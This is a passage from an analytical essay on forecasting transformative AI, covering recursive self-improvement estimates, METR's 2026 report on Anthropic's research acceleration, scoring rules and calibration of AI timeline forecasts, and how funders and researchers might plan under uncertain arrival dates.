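The forecasts above concern a period that hasn't started, but AI already contributes to AI research, and economists have tried to measure how strong this feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions acceleration would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to a *b* below 1.

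Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the extra research effort that each gain in AI capability provides
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms

They estimate the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The feedback then sustains itself if one more ECI point increases research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

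When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9% a point, which is the best available figure, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. They conclude that feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

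This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Their threefold figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency across the whole process improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, using his estimate cuts the threshold by more than half:

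| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effort needed per ECI point | Product if staff uplift is 2x | Product if staff uplift is 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10x | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift, feedback is already self-sustaining. This combination in the table deserves little weight because the fourfold figure is probably too high. But it shows that the conclusion "below the threshold" depends on uncertain inputs, so the product needs a distribution as much as *b* does.

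Other evidence could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means that research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, but algorithms are not improving faster to match, the return to research is lower. But averaging over 16 points probably understates the value of the latest one, since recent models help researchers more than earlier ones did.

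Their calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI earns, which pays for chips and data that improve the next model. With a fourfold uplift and threefold algorithmic progress, these economic loops would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The authors expect them to be slower than the software loop, so they matter more for a take-off of several years than for one of several months. Lifland made a similar point when he moved probability into the range of one to three years.

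Full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee that acceleration continues. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that part to nothing, a company can train only twice as many models for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. During a growth spurt, *b* could stay below 1 for several doublings and then rise above 1. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early doublings would then predict a take-off that is far too fast.

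Some algorithms may also work well only with enough computing power. The paper cites a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had more chips, so a take-off driven by software alone would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept building bigger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different ones.

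Even if feedback becomes self-sustaining, it might improve only some of AI's abilities. AI could get much better at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and that might be enough to accelerate AI research. It could improve more slowly at work whose quality is harder to judge. The step from SAR to TED-AI would then take longer than we would expect from the rapid progress in research, although a fast-improving AI researcher might discover better ways to improve its other abilities.

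### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 covers the speed AI research has already reached. It found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though this finding covers only well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement behind it. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

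Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who rely on public models and documents may therefore notice a take-off late.

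The measurement has several weaknesses. As Infobae notes, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's other abilities, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. A new technique can raise the pace without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an acceleration can end once companies have fully exploited the technique.

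Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them.

Neither figure clearly passes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. To reach 15% a point, reported productivity would have to double within 4.5 ECI points. If Anthropic is gaining about 30 points a year, twice the recent industry rate, it gains 4.5 points in less than two months, but the reported doubling took longer. METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration for AI alone. Over 16 points, that is 3% a point if progress rises in proportion to research effort, or about 7% if it rises only with the square root of effort.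 The higher figure roughly equals the threshold for tenfold algorithmic progress. These calculations are rough, partly because Anthropic's index may not use exactly the same scale as Epoch's.

METR's doubling is mainly evidence about *d*, the length of the next doubling. If research is already twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, she should halve *d*, which halves every time in the first table of this section. Ten doublings then take about 10 months if *b* is 0.7 and 78 months if it is 1.2. She should also expect AC and SAR sooner. But she can't tell from one measurement of speed whether the following doubling will take more or less time. She needs several measurements for that, with other causes of acceleration removed. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is evidence about *b*, but only for today's research, in which people still do much of the work. Their lead author works at METR, so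 the two sources are less independent than they look.

The sharp change in forecasts after METR's report is therefore easier to justify for arrival than for take-off. In an earlier METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's upper figure of 3x for Anthropic in late 2026 suggests such an acceleration could come sooner than most of them expected, although the measures differ. It doesn't suggest growth will keep accelerating after that.

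METR's findings about bottlenecks bear more directly on *b*. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, and it saw a significant risk of further acceleration. A shortage of any of these would slow later doublings, so the absence of one makes a low *b* more plausible. But METR said it was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Its 12-month outlook also covers only part of a take-off that lasts several years.

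Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, among other evidence, so the public version lacks the material that would do most to narrow the distribution for *b*. Zvi Mowshowitz explains that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything it considered sensitive. METR could disclose what kinds of data it had seen and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and the findings did depend on it.

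Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on both safety and commercial grounds in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in keeping its methods secret. McCandlish said that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of its research.

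## Updating and scoring a distribution

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to revise their dates within days. In most years, the news is less dramatic, and forecasters learn just that the AI they were forecasting still doesn't exist at the end of the year.

### A year without the event

Suppose that at the end of 2026 one forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2027, and another gives 5%. Someone who trusts them equally should later multiply the odds on the first forecaster by the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to what happened. If AI doesn't arrive, that ratio is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, so the first forecaster should now get 39% of their trust and the second 61%. If AI does arrive, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8, and the first forecaster's share rises to 89%.

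The evidence would favour the second forecaster tenfold only after five such misses on unrelated predictions. People who dismiss the first forecaster after one miss treat her 40% as if it had been close to 100%.

She does have to revise her own distribution. If *F* is her cumulative curve and the event hasn't happened by date *s*, her new probability of arrival by a later date *t* is:

(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

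In practice she deletes the 40% that she gave to 2027 and divides everything else by 0.6. The other figures in this example are invented too:

| Arrival | Forecast at the end of 2026 | Forecast a year later, without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | – |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 9% | 15% |
| 2030–2035 | 18% | 30% |
| 2036–2045 | 8% | 13% |
| 2046–2055 | 4% | 7% |
| After 2055, or never | 6% | 10% |

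One year later, her median has moved from August 2028 to the end of 2031, although she hasn't changed her mind about how AI works. A newspaper could truthfully report that she had pushed back her forecast by more than three years, and most readers would take that as an admission of error.

Her 80% interval also gets longer, from under 19 years to over 27. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily widen if AC began to look further off. Late dates are more spread out, partly because the project expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years.

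The right-hand column is correct only if everything else in 2027 went as she would have expected in a year without arrival. She should raise her probability for 2028 if AI was running most of the experiments at a leading company by December, and lower it if benchmark scores had stalled.

### Two scoring rules

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns it and the forecast into a number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

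*S* = ln *p*(*y*)

Here *y* is the outcome. With probabilities, the score is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Halving the probability of the true outcome always lowers the score by 0.69, and a forecaster who gave it zero probability scores minus infinity.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative curve:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *y*])² d*t*

The term 1[*t* ≥ *y*] is 0 before the arrival date and 1 from then on, which is the curve a perfect forecaster would have drawn. The CRPS measures how far the forecaster's curve was from that one. Here it is measured in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, her CRPS is the number of years by which she missed.

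A narrow forecast might give 80% to 2027–2029, 18% to 2030–2035 and 2% to later dates, while a broad one might give 30%, 35% and 35% for the same periods. For the CRPS, we assume that each forecaster spreads the probability evenly within each period and that the last period ends in 2055.

| Arrival | Log score, narrow | Log score, broad | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | −0.22 | −1.20 | 0.4 years | 3.4 years |
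| End of 2032 | −1.71 | −1.05 | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| End of 2045 | −3.91 | −1.05 | 15.1 years | 7.1 years |

The narrow forecaster wins by 0.98 on the log score if AI comes in 2028 and loses by 2.86 if it comes in 2045. If those were the only two possible years, someone would have to give 2028 a probability of more than about 74% to expect the narrow forecast to score better.

The two rules score near misses differently. Arrival on the first day of 2030 and arrival on the last day of 2035 both give the narrow forecaster a log score of −1.71, because she gave that whole period 18%. Her CRPS is 0.7 years in the first case and 5.4 in the second. The CRPS suits someone who cares how far off the forecast was, but the log score penalizes misplaced certainty more severely.

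Both rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she reports a full distribution rather than a single number, she can give the same honest answer under either rule.

Scoring can start before 2045. Suppose AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029. The narrow forecaster gave that outcome a 20% chance and the broad one gave it 70%, so their log scores on whether AI would arrive before 2030 are −1.61 and −0.36. If AI never arrives, the log score still works but the CRPS is infinite, so whoever runs the contest has to set an end date.

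Other problems are harder to fix. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a forecaster asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to answer "no", because a prize is worth little to her if the answer is "yes". A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so the dates can't be scored if governments do.

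### Can a broad forecast be wrong?

The broad forecaster may seem protected against every outcome, because her log score will be between −1.20 and −1.05 whatever the date.

But if each forecaster is right about her own probabilities, the broad one can expect a lower average score, −1.10 compared with −0.57 for the narrow one. Someone who holds the narrow view but publishes the broad one to be safe lowers her own expected score from −0.57 to −1.17. A broad forecast is therefore a poor way to win a contest unless the forecaster is actually that uncertain.

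A broad forecast can also score worse than a better-informed narrow one. If AI arrives in 2028, the narrow forecaster will have given the right period 2.7 times as much probability as the broad forecaster. That would be evidence that the narrow forecaster knew something the other didn't, but it wouldn't refute the broad forecast, just as non-arrival in 2027 wouldn't refute a 40% chance of arrival.

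Excessive breadth becomes obvious over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 unrelated questions and all 20 contain the answer, her intervals are probably too wide, since a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1% chance of that result. The complaint that nobody can fault a broad forecast is strongest for a single unprecedented event, because there is only one outcome to check the forecast against. One outcome can't decisively discredit a narrow forecast either, unless the forecast gave that outcome almost no chance.

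An accurate forecast of a rare event can score worse than an inaccurate one for decades. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the first has lost 0.99 on the log score and the second only 0.05, so anyone choosing between them by track record would pick the second. A catastrophe in the 50th year adds 3.91 to the first forecaster's loss and 6.91 to the second's, which puts the first ahead.

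### Intervals that are too narrow

People usually state ranges that are too narrow. In experiments published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Training improved people's ranges, but they were still too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa gave feedback to a new group on a first set of questions, told them about the earlier results and explained calibration at length. The share of correct answers that fell outside the group's 98% ranges dropped from 34% to 19%, but it should have been 2%.

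In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested an alternative to asking people directly for a 90% range. They divided the possible answers into intervals, asked people for the probability of each, and added up the probabilities of adjacent intervals to construct the range. In a study of temperature forecasts, ranges that people stated directly contained the true value about 30% of the time, compared with just under 74% for the constructed ones. For the dates of historical events, the figures were 54% and 77%.

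The constructed ranges were still too narrow, but the improvement was large for such a small change. One likely reason is that people who name two endpoints don't move far enough from their best guess, while people who fill in every interval have to consider the unlikely ones. AI forecasters can do the same by filling in a table of periods that includes "after 2055, or never". However, the choice of periods could influence their answers, and the date of transformative AI doesn't have a familiar range, as temperature does.

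The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has set a version of this exercise for AI, asking readers to give 90% intervals for how advanced AI will be in 2027 and in 2030 so they can check later how well they judged their own uncertainty. With 20 unrelated questions, a calibrated reader should miss about two, and would miss five or more only 4% of the time. But questions about AI are related, so a reader could miss ten of them just because progress sped up. She would learn less about her calibration from those misses than from ten misses on unrelated questions.

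### How recent AI forecasts fared

Since 2025, forecasters have been able to compare a fair number of AI forecasts with outcomes. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he published some of his own answers alongside other people's:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
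| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

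FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. His revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

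A forecast can miss because its median is too slow or because its interval is too narrow. The forecaster should correct a slow median by shifting the whole distribution, and a narrow interval by widening it, perhaps without moving the centre. On the work-tasks question, only the median was too slow, because the outcome was above the usual forecast of 4% but inside Todd's interval. His FrontierMath forecast had both faults.

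By Todd's count, three of his five outcomes fell within his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow. The count alone is weak evidence about whether the intervals were wide enough. Even if he meant them as 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of five outcomes about a quarter of the time. The size of the misses is stronger evidence, since a score near 94% is very far from 32%.

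Todd's explanation of his early errors shows how a slow median and a narrow interval can have the same cause. At the start of 2025, progress had been unusually fast for a year, and nobody knew whether it would continue at that pace or return to the older trend. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two. That was a sensible median for someone unsure which trend would hold, but it matched neither, so a narrow interval around it would have missed the outcome in both cases.

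Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step after 4% to add another two points will underestimate it. Todd thinks he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters as late as summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated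 it, so the question is strictly still open.

Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Forecasters who underestimated how fast test scores would rise did not also underestimate economic change, which matters for anyone who forecasts transformative AI by its effects on the world.

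How much we can infer about forecasters from these misses depends on how many separate mistakes they made. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see no problem, because AI's abilities rise together, so the many misses may amount to one big miss, and even good forecasters have some of those. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, and they do better than people who reason from one big idea. In AI, however, people who reason from the idea that more computing power reliably brings more ability have recently done better.

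Sempere had earlier suggested that superforecasters have a similar weakness. People who practise on questions that resolve within months learn the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" because it works well on those questions, but it may be a bad rule over longer periods.

The single-miss explanation works for forecasts made at the same time, but less well for forecasts made over several years. Astral Codex Ten says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Those who forecast in 2026 already knew about the errors of 2025, so a second error in the same direction is evidence that they hadn't adjusted enough.

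### How two forecasters' medians moved

Few people have published their AI timelines for as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The AI Futures Project has collected their medians for AGI, by which it now means TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
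| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Some of the fall from 2070 to 2030 may therefore come from changes in the question.

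In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI had both moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them around mid-2029 and mid-2033. In November, after METR's report, both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030.

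Some of the change in a forecast's median comes from the passage of time. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and the end of 2030 a year later. If his distribution was lognormal with a σ of 1, rescaling it after a year without AGI would have moved the median about eight months later. The rest of the delay, more than two and a half years, would have to come from new evidence or new reasoning.

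A change of mind is a good sign if the forecaster can name the evidence and if the earlier distribution had left room for it. Lifland's shift in July 2022 meets the first condition. After AI did far better on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than he and other forecasters had expected, he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 and put the chance of arrival by 2036 at about 20%. Some of his later shifts are harder to assess. He says he forgets exactly why he moved to 2038, though faster progress such as GPT-4 was probably part of it. He thinks he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That counts as learning if those people had better evidence, but not if he was just getting used to their view.

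The second test uses a limit on how often a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should rise. If she gives an event a 10% chance, there should be at most a 20% chance that she later raises it to 50%, because the event should happen in half of the cases where she does, and that half can't exceed the original 10%. In 2021 Lifland gave somewhat more than 10% to transformative AI by 2036, and so presumably less than 10% by 2031. In April 2025 he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2031. If he was calibrated in 2021, the chance of such a rise was at most about one in five, so the rise is weak evidence that he was overconfident then.

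One cause he has named is that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who went into AI and AI safety were selected for believing in them. That may well be true, but it led him to ignore some of their evidence.

The shift in November 2026 looks more like overconfidence. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' model-based distributions had given a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the forecasters had reason to be less sure. They had already rebuilt an earlier model because of mistakes in its equations, and they had heard reports of large gains from Anthropic's staff. Their adjustments for unknown mistakes had mostly moved AC later, although the model also needed to give more probability to faster progress.

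Large swings back and forth can also be a sign of poor calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated, the squared changes in her probability, from her first forecast to the final 0% or 100%, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she started with. For a start at 50%, that is 0.25. If she goes from 50% to 15% and back to 50%, those two changes already add up to 0.245. The last step to 0% or 100% will add another 0.25, so the total will be about twice the average.

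Kokotajlo's probability of AI before 2028 may have followed a path a little like this. In January 2025 his median was 2027, which implied a probability of at least 50%. By early 2026 he gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028, and so a lower chance by the end of 2027. In November 2026, he and his colleagues gave AI before 2028 a probability between 35% and 65%. One such path proves nothing, because the rule concerns an average. Also, his group's forecasts since August have explicitly assumed no deliberate slowdown, which by itself makes early dates more likely. A forecaster who went back and forth like this on many questions would probably be overreacting to news.

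### Predictable updates

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

P(*A*) = the sum, over all possible evidence, of P(evidence) × P(*A* | evidence)

The forecaster who puts 40% on 2027 puts 64% on arrival by the end of 2029. A year from now, there is a 40% chance that AI will have arrived, which would raise her 2029 forecast to 100%, and a 60% chance that it won't have, which would lower the forecast to 40%. Her expected forecast is therefore 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%, the same as today's. If she expected it to average 70%, she would already have reason to say 70%.

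She can follow the rule and still guess which way her probability will move. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that next month's results will raise it by two points and a 20% chance that they will lower it by eight. It will probably rise, but the average change is zero. The average change in a median doesn't have to be zero. She thinks there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 her median will have moved more than three years later, and she would be wrong to move it now.

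On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo published a new distribution and added that he had some private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines in expectation. He planned to revisit his forecast within one to three months and expected to shorten his timelines then.

Read literally, this breaks the rule. If he expected the average of his future views to be earlier, he should have published earlier dates at once. It would have been fine to expect only that his dates would probably move earlier, but "in expectation" suggests he meant the average. The most charitable interpretation is that the published distribution didn't fully reflect his view because he hadn't yet worked out how much weight to give the private information. In that case, mentioning it was more honest than leaving it out, and readers could have moved the dates slightly earlier themselves.

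In April, the AI Futures Project reported that his median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the direction he had predicted. This doesn't show that he should have made the full change in December, because most of the evidence behind it, including METR's faster trend and the release of Claude Opus 4.6, appeared only in 2026. He had also thought in December that benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but progress in coding was faster than he expected.

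In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint about the forecasts of November 2026. He writes that many of the updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If forecasters could have guessed roughly what METR would find inside Anthropic, they should have updated before the report. The complaint is fair to the extent that the companies' statements were credible. But forecasters had some reason to wait for findings from people without shares in the company, and they would have updated the other way if the report had found little acceleration.

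Extrapolating the trend in one's own past revisions is a risky way to correct a forecast, as Kokotajlo's history shows. Between 2018 and 2022, every recorded change in his median was towards an earlier date. Someone who extrapolated that pattern in January 2025 would have moved the median earlier than 2027, but over the following year he moved it to the end of 2030.

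## Planning when the date is uncertain

Anyone who planned around Kokotajlo's median for AGI would have had to replan when it moved later in 2025 and again when it moved earlier in 2026. A plan based on his whole distribution would have needed less revision, because the distribution put substantial probability on both early and late dates.

### A choice among three projects

Suppose a funder has one grant to give at the end of 2026. It could fund a lobbying campaign that would finish in one year, a training programme for researchers that would finish in five, or a new academic field that would take ten years to become useful. A project achieves nothing if it is unfinished when transformative AI arrives.

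The funder's most likely year is 2028 and her median is the end of 2030. She gives arrival a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 54% by the end of 2031 and 71.5% by the end of 2036. These numbers and the payoffs are invented.

| Project | Payoff if it finishes in time | Chance that it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 1 year | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Training programme, 5 years | 30 | 46% | 13.8 |
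| New field, 10 years | 40 | 28.5% | 11.4 |

If she planned for 2028, she would choose the campaign, the only project that would finish in time. She would also choose it if she planned for her median date. But the training programme has the highest expected payoff, even though AI will probably arrive before it finishes. It is the best of the three only if AI arrives between 2032 and 2036, which has a 17.5% chance. The campaign has a 44% chance of being best.

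Someone who is spending her own time faces a different choice, because after a one-year project she can start another. If each one is worth as much as the first, five in a row have an expected payoff of 31.8. A five-year project would have to be worth more than 69 to beat that. Even with no chance of AI arriving, it would have to be worth more than 50.

### Ord's advice

In Forethought's essay, Ord warns governments against choosing whichever date suits them from the range that experts find credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he said the town needs an evacuation plan in case it has only a year, which is too short to build defences. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it has ten years.

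He also warns against waiting for experts to agree, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hasty, blunt measures. METR's report on Anthropic shows that forecasters can learn a lot before then, so waiting has some value. But many of the forecasts that followed left perhaps a year to act, which is too short for much of the work a government might have postponed.

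Planning for AI to arrive late means planning for a world that has changed. If AI arrives in 2028, today's leading companies and technologies will probably still matter, and the United States will probably have the same president. By 2035, the country will be in the presidential term after next. Ord suggests that by then a bursting financial bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. US export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment could have made strict regulation of AI popular.

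Ord doesn't predict any of these events, but he thinks their possibility should affect what people work on. He recommends being more open to approaches that wouldn't work today and less keen on ones that depend on current politics. For example, a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away but might be the most important project if it were ten years away. He also advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies and governments.

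His main example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The 80% depends on Ord's own distribution. Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which had a median only four years away, the book would keep less than half its value. But even if the book lost half its value, it would still be the best option unless the next-best one was more than half as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

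Some long projects also grow as they go on. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded. Most new organisations and fields presumably do much worse, so a planner should use the average payoff across all such projects.

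### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. His main reason was leverage, meaning how much good a given amount of work does in the futures it is aimed at. Ord had already acknowledged one source of leverage, which is that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each can achieve more. He thought this sometimes mattered more than the chance of finishing too late.

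Greenblatt added that work for early arrival is easier to target, because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He also considered early arrival more dangerous, so good work could prevent more harm, and he expected people to reason better about near and concrete problems. He thought work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

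More danger doesn't always mean more leverage, though. If no research could make AI safe by 2027, safety research aimed at that year would achieve nothing. Mowshowitz writes that he hasn't seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If no such plan exists, most of the leverage in the 2027 case comes from delaying AI.

Other readers doubted that preparing for AI to arrive early does little harm if it arrives late. One argued that Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early AI to justify advancing the technology. Another pointed out that a student has few ways to help if AI arrives soon without giving up a career, which they can do only once.

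Greenblatt had most sympathy for a different objection, that much of the work should perhaps aim to make a good future better instead of preventing a catastrophe, and that such work may have more leverage if AI arrives late. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain.

### Probability times leverage

One way to compare the two kinds of work is to multiply the probability of each future by the leverage of work aimed at it. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that work aimed at early arrival has three times the leverage of work aimed at late arrival:

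- early: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
- late: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

If every extra hour were as useful as the last, all the effort should go to late arrival. Usually, though, people take the best opportunities first, so each extra hour adds less. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of effort, so four times as much work does twice as much good. If *x* is the share of effort aimed at early arrival, the total benefit is:

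0.6 × √*x* + 0.8 × √(1 − *x*)

The total is highest when *x* is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.8²), or 36%. It is then 1.0, compared with 0.8 if all the effort goes to late arrival and 0.6 if it all goes to early arrival. The share for early arrival is therefore nearly twice its 20% probability.

The best split changes a lot with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Weight on early | Weight on late | Best share for early |
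|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Early arrival has a 30% chance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Early work has 5 times the leverage | 1.0 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Both kinds of work have equal leverage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Late work does twice as much good | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12% |
| An hour of early work also does as much as 15 minutes of late work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57% |

In the last row, early work gains 0.2 because a quarter of it is still useful if AI comes late. If half of it were still useful, the best share for early work would be 100%. So Greenblatt's claim that such work transfers well could matter even more than his claims about leverage.

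If nothing transfers, early work gets the greater weight once its leverage exceeds four or the probability of early arrival exceeds 25%, with the other inputs unchanged. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years. If the same probability applied to transformative AI, early work would get the greater weight at any leverage above one.

Nobody has a good way to measure leverage, and it can change quickly. If early work has high leverage because few people do it, that leverage falls as more people take it up.

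### Hedging, betting and the community's portfolio

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. If AI doesn't arrive early, someone who hedged still has other work under way, unlike someone who bet on early arrival.

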